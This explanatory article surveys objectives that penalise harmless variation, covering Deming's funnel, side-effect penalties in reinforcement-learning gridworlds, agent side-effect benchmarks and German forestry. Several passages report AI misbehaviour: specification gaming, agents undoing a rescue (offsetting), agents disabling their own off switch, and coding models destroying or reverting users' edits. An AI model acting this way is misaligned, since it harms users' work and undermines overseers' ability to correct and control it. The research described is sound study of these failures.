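# Over-specified objectives that treat harmless variation as error

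## What it means for an objective to specify too much

An objective is the standard used to judge how well a system is doing, such as the reward that trains a robot, the test a program has to pass, or the rule a government office uses to work out who owes it money. An objective specifies too much when it fixes a feature that nobody cares about, so that harmless differences in that feature count as errors. Effort then goes into removing the differences or penalising whoever shows them. The Greek parable for this is Procrustes, the bandit who stretched his guests or cut them down to fit the bed. The opposite mistake is to leave out something people value, as King Midas did when he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat. Foresters specified too much with tables of expected timber yields, and the Australian government did so with averaged incomes. Developers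 of language models (programs that generate text) now meet the same problem in the checkers and tests that grade their models' answers.

### Intended goal, specified objective, learned goal

When people say what a system is "for", they tend to conflate three things. The *intended goal* is what the people who build or commission the system want from it, whether or not they have written it down. The *specified objective* is the reward, loss, test or rule that scores the system. The *learned goal* is what a trained system pursues, which observers have to infer from its behaviour in new situations. A fixed rule, such as a formula for calculating a debt, has only the first two because nobody trained it.

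Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, make nearly the same distinctions between what they call the ideal, design and revealed objectives, which they gloss as wishes, blueprint and behaviour. Under their deliberately minimal definition, a system has a goal if its behaviour can be viewed as performing some task well. The definition doesn't require the system to represent the goal internally or want anything. Several goals can therefore fit the same behaviour, and they can be distinguished only in a situation where they call for different actions.

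*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) defines "misspecification" as the gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented, including the training environment and training algorithm as well as the reward. Such a gap can lead to *specification gaming*, also called reward hacking, in which the system scores well on the specified objective but fails the intended goal. *Goal misgeneralisation* is a different failure, in which the training reward was correct but the system, in a new situation, uses the skills it learned to pursue some other goal. For example, an agent may keep following a partner that leads it to the wrong places.

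### Too little and too much

A Lego task shows the first kind of mistake and, with a small change, the second. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that was supposed to put a red block on top of a blue one. It learned by reinforcement learning, trying actions and shifting towards those that earned more reward, and the reward was for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. This mistake is *omission*, in which the objective lacks features that matter to the intended goal.

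Now suppose that a cautious designer adds the missing criteria, but also requires the stack to stand at the exact centre of the table. A stack two centimetres to the left is just as good, yet it now scores as a failure, and the agent will spend time nudging it into place. This is *over-specification*, in which the objective fixes a feature that does not matter to the intended goal. Over-specification can also penalise a success that nobody foresaw. Krakovna and colleagues count as a desirable surprise Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. An objective that scored each move by its closeness to what human experts usually play would have marked it as an error.

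One objective can easily contain both mistakes, and the habit that cures omission (add another criterion) is a good way to produce over-specification.

The theory of objectives that leave things out is better developed than the theory of objectives that specify too much. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which a person values, and limited resources to spread over them. A robot receives a proxy, an objective that mentions only some of the attributes, and changes the world step by step to score higher on it. If this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could still lower an unmentioned attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned one, and score higher. In the paper's example, a recommendation system has four valued attributes and a proxy that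 covers two of them. The true value rises at first and then falls, whichever two the designer picks.

That model does not allow for over-specification, because the robot's proxy can include only attributes the person wants more of, never one that is worthless to her. The result is a strong argument against leaving attributes out, but it gives no reason to think that adding more is safe.

Software engineers had names for both faults decades earlier. In a list of "seven sins of the specifier", Meyer (1985) called the first "silence", a feature of the problem that no part of the text covers. His term "overspecification" refers to an element of the text that corresponds to a feature of some possible solution but to no feature of the problem. Meyer (2018) restates the principle behind this term in *The Formal Picnic approach to requirements*. Requirements describe what a system should do, independently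 of how it will do it, whereas an overspecified text also includes some of the how.

Meyer's sense is slightly narrower than the one needed here, which covers any irrelevant feature, whether or not it comes from a solution somebody had in mind. In this wider sense, "over-specification" is a convenient label for problems that researchers name separately. Those who study the side effects of AI agents call them interference, those who work on answer checkers usually call them false negatives, and people who maintain coding benchmarks complain of overly strict tests.

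### False rejection and false acceptance

When the objective is a pass-or-fail test, a *false rejection* is a harmless or correct case that fails, and a *false acceptance* is a harmful or incorrect case that passes. Adding a condition that every case must meet can only turn passes into failures, so a surplus condition causes false rejections and never false acceptances, while a missing condition does the reverse.

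In published error rates, "positive" and "negative" can have opposite meanings in different fields. People who build answer checkers count a correct answer as a positive, so they call a rejected correct answer a false negative. People who build alarms count the alarm as the positive, so they call an alarm set off by burnt toast a false positive. Both errors are false rejections, so comparing a checker's "false positive rate" with an alarm's means comparing opposite mistakes.

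### Effort spent on the wrong feature

A small calculation shows how a surplus feature takes effort away from one that matters. Let the state of some system have two features, x and y, and let its loss, the number that it tries to make small, be

(x − 10)² + (y − 5)²

People want x to be 10 and don't care about y, but the formula also sets a target of 5 for y, perhaps because y was 5 when someone wrote it. Now x is 8 and y is 9, so the gaps are 2 and 4. Three units of effort are available, which can be divided between x and y in any proportion, and each unit closes one unit of gap.

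Because the loss squares the gaps, reducing the larger gap lowers the loss more. One unit used on y cuts its squared gap from 16 to 9, a reduction of 7, while the same unit used on x would cut its squared gap from 4 to 1, a reduction of 3. The minimiser therefore uses two units on y, which brings both gaps to 2, and splits the third evenly. In total, y gets 2.5 units and x gets half a unit, which leaves x 1.5 short. A person with the same three units would use two to close the gap in x and have one left over.

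The minimiser's outcome scores much better under the specified objective, with a loss of 1.5² + 1.5², or 4.5. The person's loss is 9, even if she spends the spare unit on y to improve the score. A better optimiser would not help, because it would only reach 4.5 more reliably.

The harm done by the surplus term depends on how much effort is available. With six units, both gaps close, x ends where people want it, and the only loss is four wasted units. With two units or fewer, all the effort goes to y and x does not move. An objective like this can therefore look harmless in a trial with ample resources and then do damage when resources are short. The harm also depends on the weight of the surplus term. With three units of effort, the shortfall in x is 1.5. Multiplying the y term by a tenth reduces that shortfall to about 0.27, while doubling the y term means no effort goes to x.

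Deleting the y term cures the problem completely, provided that nobody really does care about y. If somebody does, the deletion is an omission.

### Correcting noise: Deming's funnel

In that example the deviation in y was real but did not matter. Effort can also be wasted on correcting something that does matter, if the deviation is noise. The American statistician W. Edwards Deming, known for his work on quality in manufacturing, demonstrated this with a funnel and a marble, an idea he credited to a colleague, Lloyd Nelson. As Georgantzas and Orsini describe it in *Tampering Dynamics*, someone repeatedly drops a marble through a funnel aimed at a mark on a sheet of paper, and the marble comes to rest near the mark, in a slightly different place each time. One rule is to leave the funnel alone. Another, which sounds more careful, is to move the funnel after each drop by the amount of the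 last miss, in the opposite direction.

The second rule makes the results worse. Write e(t) for the random error of drop number t, the distance by which the marble would miss if the funnel pointed straight at the mark. After drop t − 1 the rule leaves the funnel displaced by −e(t−1). The next marble adds its own fresh error, so its deviation from the mark is

e(t) − e(t−1)

The errors are independent, so their variances add, and the variance of the result is twice what it would have been with the funnel left alone. Take three errors of +2, −1 and +1. Without adjustment, those are the deviations, and their squares sum to 6. With adjustment, the deviations become +2, −3 and +2, and their squares sum to 17. The sum more than doubles here because these errors alternate in sign; over a long run, the ratio settles at two. Under a third rule, which places the funnel over the marble's last resting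 point, the marble wanders away from the target.

Deming called this tampering. Georgantzas and Orsini define it as reacting to the ordinary variation in a process as if it had a special cause, such as a broken machine. In their everyday example, each person who enters a conference room turns the thermostat up or down based on how the room feels as they walk in. The Deming Institute gives the example of a manager who rewrites a policy after the latest staff satisfaction survey.

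The control engineer Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepts that active control sometimes increases variance, but objects that this is uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control has worked very well for decades. The difference is that many factory processes drift, so an error persists because its cause is still there, whereas in Deming's set-up each error vanishes before the next drop.

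Suppose instead that the same three numbers, +2, −1 and +1, are lasting shifts in where the process is centred, each added to the one before, and that there is no other error. Left alone, the process now deviates by +2, +1 and +2, and the rule that did harm before helps.

| What +2, −1, +1 are | Deviations if left alone | Deviations if corrected each time |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | +2, −1, +1 (squares sum to 6) | +2, −3, +2 (squares sum to 17) |
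| Lasting shifts | +2, +1, +2 (squares sum to 9) | +2, −1, +1 (squares sum to 6) |

So before correcting a deviation, one has to know whether it is noise or a change that matters, and its size alone does not show which. Most real processes contain both. Little (2013), in *Process Management in a Non-Stationary World*, follows the statisticians George Box and Alberto Luceño in treating pure noise and pure drift as the two ends of one model with a single parameter θ, which is 1 for noise and 0 for a random walk. If an adjustment takes full effect at the next step, the best policy is to correct a fraction 1 − θ of each deviation, which means correcting none of it for pure noise, as Deming advised, and all of it for a random walk, as in the rule he ridiculed.

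Someone who does not know θ can hedge by correcting only a small part of each deviation. In Little's simulated data, the right correction was half of each deviation, but correcting a fifth gave similar results. If the process is pure noise, correcting a fifth raises the variance by only about 11 per cent, whereas full correction doubles it.

Kacker and Zhang (2008), in *On-Line Process Control*, hold that manufacturing and measurement processes are usually nonstationary, meaning that their behaviour shifts over time. The most concrete evidence comes from a General Electric polymer plant. Vander Wiel, Tucker and colleagues (1992), in *Algorithmic Statistical Process Control*, agree with Deming that automatic adjustment can harm a process whose errors are independent, but the errors at this plant were not independent. Some material stayed in each reactor between batches and the plant reused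 its solvents, so if one batch came out too viscous, the next was likelier to as well. The team fitted a model to separate the part of each deviation that carries over to later batches from the part that doesn't, such as laboratory measurement error. They used the model to derive a rule for the next dose of catalyst, in which the latest deviation counts for about 60 per cent of a full correction.

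From records of 106 batches from 1988, they calculated a typical error of 4.15 units under skilled operators. They estimated that it would have been 6.00 if nobody had adjusted the catalyst and 2.96 under the rule. After the plant adopted the rule, together with a chart to flag sudden changes, the standard deviation of viscosity fell by 35 per cent, and the staff credited much of the drop to the system.

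*Statistical Process Control and Automatic Process Control* (Kramer and Box, 1992) lists costs, along with the nature of the disturbance, among the things that decide how to control a process. The polymer plant could correct freely because a little more or less catalyst cost almost nothing compared with an off-target batch. When a correction is expensive, or falls on a person who has done nothing wrong, it makes sense to leave more deviations alone.

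## The sushi experiment: a side-effect penalty that punishes harmless change

"Leave everything else alone" is hard to write into a reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a room as quickly as possible, with a vase on the shortest path. The reward depends only on speed, so the agent walks into the vase. The designer can fix this omission by adding a penalty for broken vases. But the room may also contain a lamp and a sleeping cat, and nobody can list everything an agent ought not to disturb. Researchers therefore looked for a general penalty, one that needs no list, on *side effects*, meaning changes to the world that the task does not require.

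The usual form subtracts the penalty from the task reward at every step, so that the agent receives

r − β · d(state; baseline)

Here r is the reward for the task, the baseline is a reference state of the world, d measures how far the current state deviates from it, and β sets how heavily deviation counts. The weight β matters because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the benefit of saving a moment by walking through the vase, but not the large reward for the omelette.

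The designer still has to choose a baseline, and the natural choice is the state of the world when the agent started. That works well as long as only the agent changes anything.

### A dish on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues built a small gridworld called Sushi to show what happens when other things do change. In a gridworld, the agent moves around a board one square at a time. After each move, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right, and a hungry diner eats the sushi if it reaches the end of the belt. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square. It can get there without touching the dish, or it can step into the dish's square, which takes the dish off the belt. Both routes take the same number of steps.

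People are supposed to eat in a restaurant, and the diner's meal has nothing to do with the agent's task. But eating the meal irreversibly changes the starting state, so an agent with a starting-state penalty loses reward when the diner eats. It can avoid the loss by taking the dish away, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*. The starting state here is like the surplus target for y in the calculation of wasted effort, because the objective fixes a feature at the value it happened to have at the start.

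The agent's penalty for the meal depends on d. The paper's measures build on R(x; y), the reachability of state y from state x. In a world without chance, if the agent needs N steps to get from x to y, then R(x; y) is γ^N, where γ is a discount factor such as 0.99. If the agent cannot get there, R is 0. If γ is 1, R is 1 for any state the agent can reach, however many steps it takes.

*Unreachability* is 1 − R(state; baseline), so it depends only on how easily the agent can get back to the baseline. Its weakness is that any irreversible act brings the maximum penalty of 1, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* takes every possible state x into account, and averages what the agent has lost:

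d(state; baseline) = average over all x of max(R(baseline; x) − R(state; x), 0)

A hundred broken vases put far more states out of reach than one does, so they cost more.

### The arithmetic with three states

A simplified version of Sushi has only three states: the dish is on the belt, or set aside, or eaten. The agent can put back a dish that it has set aside, but nobody can put back a dish that the diner has eaten. With γ at 1, the reachabilities are these:

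| From | to "on belt" | to "set aside" | to "eaten" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On belt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Set aside | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eaten | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The baseline is the starting state, "on belt". If the diner has eaten, two of the three states are unreachable, so the relative reachability penalty is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 2/3. If the agent has set the dish aside, every state is still reachable and the penalty is 0. The agent therefore loses 2β/3 for each step after the meal, but nothing if it takes the dish away. Since both routes to the goal are equally short, any positive β, however small, makes the agent prefer to take the dish away.

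Replacing the starting state with the *inaction baseline*, the state the world would have reached by now if the agent had done nothing, removes the agent's reason to interfere without changing the measure itself. If the agent does nothing, the belt delivers the dish and the diner eats it, so the baseline becomes "eaten". The meal then has a penalty of 0 because it matches the baseline. Setting the dish aside also has a penalty of 0, because every state reachable from the baseline is still reachable.

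The agent is now merely indifferent between setting the dish aside and leaving it. If d counted gains in reachability as well as losses, setting a dish aside would incur a penalty of 2/3 relative to the inaction baseline, giving the agent a reason to leave the diner's food alone.

### What the agents did

Krakovna and colleagues trained agents by tabular Q-learning, in which the agent updates a table of the reward it expects from each action in each state. Each agent played 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. A performance function, hidden from the agent, measured how well its behaviour matched what the designer wanted. A score of 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the undesired behaviour, which in Sushi is taking the dish. The published scores are averages over 20 random seeds.

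They also tested a third measure, *attainable utility*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues had proposed. It averages the change in the agent's best attainable score across a set of arbitrary reward functions.

With no penalty, the agent scored 0.8, because it had no reason to prefer either route and left the dish alone most of the time. With relative reachability or attainable utility measured from the starting state, it scored 0. The penalty was meant to make the agent careful, but it made the agent interfere with the dish consistently instead of occasionally. With either measure and the inaction baseline, the agent scored close to 1. A badly chosen weight can't explain the 0, because the researchers tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 for every penalty and kept the one that performed best.

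Unreachability, the cruder measure, did not make the agent take the dish in Sushi, even with the starting-state baseline. It would have done so in the three-state version, where the penalty is 1 for "eaten" and 0 for "set aside". On the full board, the starting state is out of reach whatever the agent does, so the penalty stays at its maximum of 1 and, being constant, cannot affect the agent's choices.

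The same insensitivity made unreachability useless in another gridworld, Box, where the agent has to push a box out of its way. It can push the box into a corner, where the box gets stuck permanently, or to the right, which takes slightly longer but leaves the box movable. The agent cannot restore the exact starting position after either push, so unreachability gives both the maximum penalty, and the agent chose the shorter route, pushing the box into the corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility penalize the corner push more, and with these penalties the agent pushed the box to the right.

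These results date from 2018 and come from very small boards. The researchers computed reachability between all pairs of states, which they say is intractable for environments more complex than gridworlds.

### Putting the vase back

The inaction baseline has a different fault when the agent's task is to prevent something. In the Vase world, a vase on the belt will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so it soon contains a broken vase, and the agent is penalized because the rescued vase is intact. After collecting its 50 points, the agent therefore puts the vase back on the belt and lets it break. Krakovna and colleagues call this *offsetting*.

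The penalty that drives this can be tiny. In an example that again has three states (on the belt, off the belt, broken), counts only losses, and sets γ to 0.99, "broken" has a reachability of 1 from the baseline. If an agent with a rescued vase needs three steps to get it broken, the penalty is (1 − 0.99³)/3, or about 0.01 per step, multiplied by β. That is small compared with 50 points, but the agent already has those points and no other reward is at stake.

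With γ at 1 the penalty vanishes, because the agent can still reach every state after rescuing the vase. The versions that ignored time and counted only losses passed the test. Those that also counted gains all led to offsetting, because they penalise the rescue itself.

The repair was the *stepwise inaction baseline*, the state that the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its most recent action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off. The rescue costs the agent something only at the step that earns the reward, and afterwards there is no remaining penalty to cancel. For relative reachability with γ at 0.99, counting losses only, the agents behaved as follows:

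| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the diner's dish away | Rescues the vase |
| Inaction since the start | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the dish | Rescues the vase |

The stepwise baseline has to compare future effects as well as immediate ones. If the agent puts a vase on a belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing at that step. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures in which the agent does nothing, one starting from the current state and the other from the state that would have resulted without the last action. For both inaction baselines, they gave the agent a perfect model of what happens when it does nothing, which nobody has for a real kitchen.

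"Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. The paper gives the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing at any moment, the car crashes, so spilling coffee adds no damage beyond the baseline and the agent isn't penalized for it. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) add in *SafeLife 1.0* that such an agent may conclude that taking its hands off the wheel is the least disruptive action.

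The choice between counting only losses and counting every change also involves a tradeoff. In a world where the agent could disable its own off switch, agents with the inaction baseline disabled it when the penalty counted only losses, but not when the penalty counted every change. Krakovna and colleagues add that counting every change makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes that people want.

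### Future tasks

Two years later, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) argued in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else, such as put flowers in a vase, which it can't do if it has broken the vase. They therefore replaced the penalty with a bonus for every possible future task that the agent could still complete. Each task is to reach some state of the world, and all states are equally likely to be the target.

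On its own, this bonus produces interference again, since some future task might involve the sushi. The paper formally defines an agent as having an incentive to interfere if, when the bonus is its only reward, it can do better than by following a default policy, such as doing nothing.

A two-state example shows how strong the incentive is. The world starts in state 0 and moves to state 1 by default, with no way back, but the agent can hold it in state 0. Holding it there keeps both futures open at the price of one step's delay, whereas letting it go forecloses state 0 for good. The agent gains by holding the world in place unless

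F(0) ≤ (1 − γ) · F(1)

where F gives the probability of each future task. With γ at 0.99, the task that needs state 1 has to be at least a hundred times likelier than the task that needs state 0 before the agent lets events take their course.

The remedy is again a baseline. Alongside the real agent, the method simulates a second agent that has followed the default policy since the start, and the real agent earns the bonus for a future task only if both could complete it. Once the diner has eaten the sushi in the second agent's world, tasks that need the sushi no longer earn a bonus. Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes interference in any world without chance, and in such worlds the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability. In the new version of Sushi, where interfering meant taking a longer path, the agent interfered in every episode without the baseline and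 in none with it. When a small neural network estimated the bonus, which is the version that might scale, the baseline reduced the average number of interferences per episode from 0.64 to 0.05.

The 2020 paper also abandons the stepwise baseline. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If deviations are instead measured from the start of the episode, a broken vase still counts as one, and the agent has a reason to close the door.

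Closing the door and putting the rescued vase back on the belt are both offsetting, since each undoes the agent's earlier action. Closing the door is good because opening it was only a means to the task, but putting the vase back is bad because saving it was the task. A measure of change alone cannot distinguish the two. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to do so, by rewarding the agent for every moment that the vase is intact rather than once for taking it off the belt.

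Random events remained an open problem. If a visitor who walks into a room has a one in ten chance of knocking over a vase, the agent should not stop the visitor when the vase would fall, or break the vase itself when the visitor would have left it standing. To do this, the agent would have to know which case it was in, and the researchers could not say how to provide that knowledge outside a simulation.

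### SafeLife: interference in a restless world

Wainwright and Eckersley released the SafeLife test suite in 2019. It builds on Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which each cell lives or dies at every step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent has to create patterns in some places or remove red ones in others. Fragile green patterns lie around the board, and on some boards "spawners" keep producing yellow cells at random. If the agent disturbs a yellow pattern, the pattern soon grows back.

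One of their penalties charges the agent an amount λ for each cell that differs from its starting value, apart from the agent itself and its goals. Wainwright and Eckersley did not expect it to do well on changing boards, since a starting-state baseline "counts all natural dynamics as side effects". On the task of removing red patterns with spawners present, averaged over 100 boards with ten plays of each, the results were:

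| λ | Task score | Steps taken | Disruption of green | Disruption of yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Scores are fractions of the maximum, and random variation alone produces a yellow disruption of about 0.1. At λ = 0.5, the penalty slightly reduced damage to the green patterns, but the agent suppressed nearly all the yellow growth, which was harmless and would have returned anyway, and took more than seven times as long. Some of that time may have another cause, because Wainwright and Eckersley also report that the heavy losses early in each episode discouraged agents from moving on to the next board. In an otherwise empty region, agents with this penalty destroyed the spawners.

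The effect did not appear everywhere. When the task was to create patterns, yellow disruption stayed near 0.1 until λ reached 1.5, and by then the agent was achieving almost nothing. On boards without spawners, the same penalty worked roughly as intended, reducing damage to the green patterns but also lowering the task score.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, brought attainable utility to the same boards. Their agent receives

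R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

where R is the task reward, and Qᵢ(s, a) is how much of the i-th of n auxiliary rewards the agent could still earn after taking action a in state s. The comparison is with doing nothing at this step, so it is a stepwise baseline. The agent learns the Q values from experience, which removes the need for a perfect simulator. A single auxiliary reward, which a neural network derived from random exploration without any information about the task, was enough.

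On boards with spawners where the task was to create patterns, the attainable utility agent earned 111 per cent of the reward of an agent that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and caused 39 per cent as many side effects. An agent with a starting-state penalty usually earned no reward on these boards. On static boards the results were mixed. In the easier of two pattern-creation tasks, the attainable utility agent caused 28 per cent as many side effects as the unpenalised agent and earned more reward. In the harder task, where the boards held more green cells, it caused 63 per cent as many and earned less. In a removal task it cut side effects by only a quarter, and the starting-state penalty did much better. The side-effect score counts only green cells, so it doesn't measure how much the agents interfered with the yellow ones. Turner and colleagues also found that once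 λ passed a certain point, the agent stopped moving.

### Where the weight comes from

In all this work the designer picks the weight of the penalty by trial and error. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, derive it instead, from a game in which the agent begins with an uncertain idea of what people want and learns the truth at some later, random time. If the chance of learning it at each step is p, then the best plan balances the reward that the agent expects now against its ability to serve whatever goal it is later given, and the weight on the second part is the odds, p/(1 − p). With a chance of one in ten per step, the weight is 1/9, and with an even chance it is 1. (The paper has the weight growing without limit as p falls towards zero, which is the wrong way round for its own formula.)

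The do-nothing baseline term in the derived formula is the same whatever the agent does, so it cannot change which plan is best. That leaves only an incentive to keep options open, and a dish set aside keeps more options open than an eaten one. The agent therefore leaves the diner's dish alone only if its uncertain estimate of what people want already gives enough weight to people eating their lunch. Whether a change is harmless depends on what people want, and using a baseline amounts to a rough guess that what would have happened anyway is probably all right.

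That guess fails when what would have happened anyway is terrible. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) built gridworlds based on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who fell in. In one, a vat with a person trapped inside stands on the agent's shortest path. An agent trained only to reach its goal smashed the vat to get through, accidentally freeing the person in 98.7 per cent of episodes. With a side-effect penalty added, the agent walked round the vat, and the rate fell to 0.3 per cent. Adding a term that had the agent estimate the trapped person's situation from its own experience of being stuck raised the rate to 99.8 per cent. The penalty here stopped the agent from making a change it should have made, rather than leading it to prevent a harmless one as in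 Sushi.

### Agents that edit files and send emails

Side effects are now a practical problem for language models that act through software tools. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's June 2026 system card put the rate of destructive behaviour in internal simulations at 0.019 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, against 0.003 per cent for GPT-5.5. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly addressed side effects when testing such agents rather than when training them. One exception is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on attainable utility and replaces the fixed weight λ with one that adjusts as the agent runs, with a formal guarantee on how often violations occur. This method determines how heavily to penalise a deviation, but the designer still has to decide what counts as one.

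*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures side effects without using a baseline state. For each of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, its researchers list the changes the user has authorised and count any other change the agent itself makes as "collateral damage". The count excludes events the agent did not cause, so an agent cannot improve its score by stopping other people from doing things. Eleven models attempted every task. They made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of all runs and in 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rates for individual models ranged from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

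A list of permitted changes can itself be too strict. In one task, the user asks the agent to move a review meeting that includes outside partners. Sending the partners the new time counts as damage, though many users would be annoyed if the agent didn't. In the ambiguous tasks, where the agent should ask which of two emails the user means, any change made before asking is a violation, even if the agent guesses correctly. These tasks account for much of the total number of violations. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1 per cent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The researchers acknowledge that they measure compliance with an authorisation rather than harm, and they call their boundary a default, not a universally correct one.

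The closest present-day parallel to the sushi agent is a programming assistant. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that Codex models, which write and edit code, were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they came across edits the user had made while the models were working. The card does not explain why. The models may have treated their own last version of the files as correct and the user's edits as damage to repair, but they might also have acted this way just to get a clean folder to work in.

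To address this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model when it did not revert them. This method is much narrower than relative reachability because it protects only conflicting edits made by a user. It also doesn't need a model of the world or a definition of doing nothing. OpenAI also added instructions for the model to clarify with the user before continuing when edits conflict with its own work.

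## Forests planted to a yield table and fires put out by rule

In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony rebuilt their forests to match a table of expected timber, whereas the sushi agent only tried to keep its world in its starting state. *Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the political scientist James Scott, opens with their story as a parable of what happens when a state simplifies something in order to manage it. The optimiser here is an institution, and its specified objective was a steady, predictable volume of saleable wood.

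### The standard tree

A ruler who lived partly off timber sales wanted to know how much his officials could cut each year without running out. They could not measure every tree, so they sampled. In one method Scott describes, assistants walked side by side through a test plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and hammered the matching nail into every trunk. Each assistant started with a known number of nails, so they could count the trees of each size by subtracting the nails left over.

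The next step was to turn trees into timber. Mathematicians treated the trunk as a cone. A trunk 30 metres tall and 40 centimetres across at the base, for instance, would hold

⅓ × π × 0.2² × 30 ≈ 1.26 cubic metres

They checked such figures against real trees to arrive at a *Normalbaum*, or standard tree, for each size. Multiplying the standard trees' volumes by the nail counts gave the timber in the plot, and scaling that up gave the timber in the forest. Foresters then drew up yield tables, which list how much timber a hectare of a given quality should hold at each age if the trees grow normally.

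A yield table works best for a stand of trees of the same species and age. The old forests were mixed in both respects, so foresters began to replace them with ones that fit the table. They felled the old trees, cleared the undergrowth, and planted a single species in straight rows, all in the same year. They usually chose a conifer, above all Norway spruce, which grows fast and sells well. Each block now matched one line of the table, and all its trees would be ready to fell at the same time.

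### What the foresters cleared away

The yield table left out most of what villagers took from the woods. Scott lists leaves for fodder and thatch, fruit for people and animals, branches for fences and kindling, bark and roots for medicine and tanning, and sap for resin. Villagers also grazed their animals there. All of this mattered to somebody but brought the treasury little money, and the planted forest supplied much less of it.

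Undergrowth, fallen wood and mixed species had also helped sustain the forest itself. Leaf litter from broadleaved trees rots into a mild humus that feeds the next generation of trees, and dead or hollow trunks house insects, woodpeckers and owls, some of which eat the pests that attack living trees. Scott recounts how German foresters later tried to restore some of these functions by hand. They hung nesting boxes in place of hollow trees, reintroduced spiders, and raised ant colonies that schoolchildren tended.

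Leaving out fodder and resin was an omission, but requiring one species, one age and straight rows was closer to over-specification, since a buyer of planks doesn't care whether a beech grew next to the tree they came from. Uniformity did make the stands cheaper for the foresters to count, tend and fell. Their mistake, if they made one, was to treat everything that departed from the pattern as waste.

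### Where the figure of 20 to 30 per cent comes from

The first planted stands grew so well that few foresters wanted the mixed forest back. According to Scott, the trouble appeared in the second rotation, or cycle from planting to felling, with a production loss of 20 to 30 per cent.

The figure of a 20 to 30 per cent loss comes from the Munich forester Richard Plochmann's *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany*, which Oregon State University published in 1968. Scott quotes the passage from Chris Maser's book *The Redesigned Forest*. Foresters grade ground into site classes by how well trees grow on it. Plochmann wrote that a drop of one or two classes over two or three generations of pure spruce was well known and often observed, and he equated that drop with the 20 to 30 per cent loss.

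Plochmann also explained how it happens. Spruce has shallow roots, but on former hardwood soil the first generation could follow the deep channels the old roots had left and live off the humus the hardwoods had built up. By the second generation the soil had compacted and the roots stayed near the surface. Spruce needles also rot slowly and form an acid layer that leaches the soil. This harms the organisms that break the needles down, which slows the rotting further.

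The mechanism is plausible, but the passage includes no specific plots or measurements, so the figure is an expert's summary of what his profession believed. The dates also call for caution. In Maunder and Mason's *An Interview with Richard P. Plochmann* (1969), Plochmann says German spruce and pine grow on rotations of about 80 to 120 years. A stand planted in 1800 and felled every 80 years would have entered its third generation in 1960, only eight years before his book. Some plantations were older and some foresters felled sooner, but there cannot have been many third-generation stands to observe.

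### What historians and growth studies add

The plantations in Scott's story should also be compared with the forests they replaced, which were often in a poor state. Buggel, in *Forestry in the German Democratic Republic*, writes that devastation over large areas had been the rule, and that wood was scarcest in industrial regions such as Saxony, where mines, glassworks and ironworks consumed it. Scott himself notes that foresters first planted spruce to restore overused woodland. Buggel wrote from Tharandt, home of Saxony's forestry school, so he was hardly a neutral judge of his predecessors' achievements. The historian Joachim Radkau has argued that rulers exaggerated the wood shortage to justify taking control of the forests. Even so, in many places a flourishing mixed forest was not a realistic alternative to a spruce plantation.

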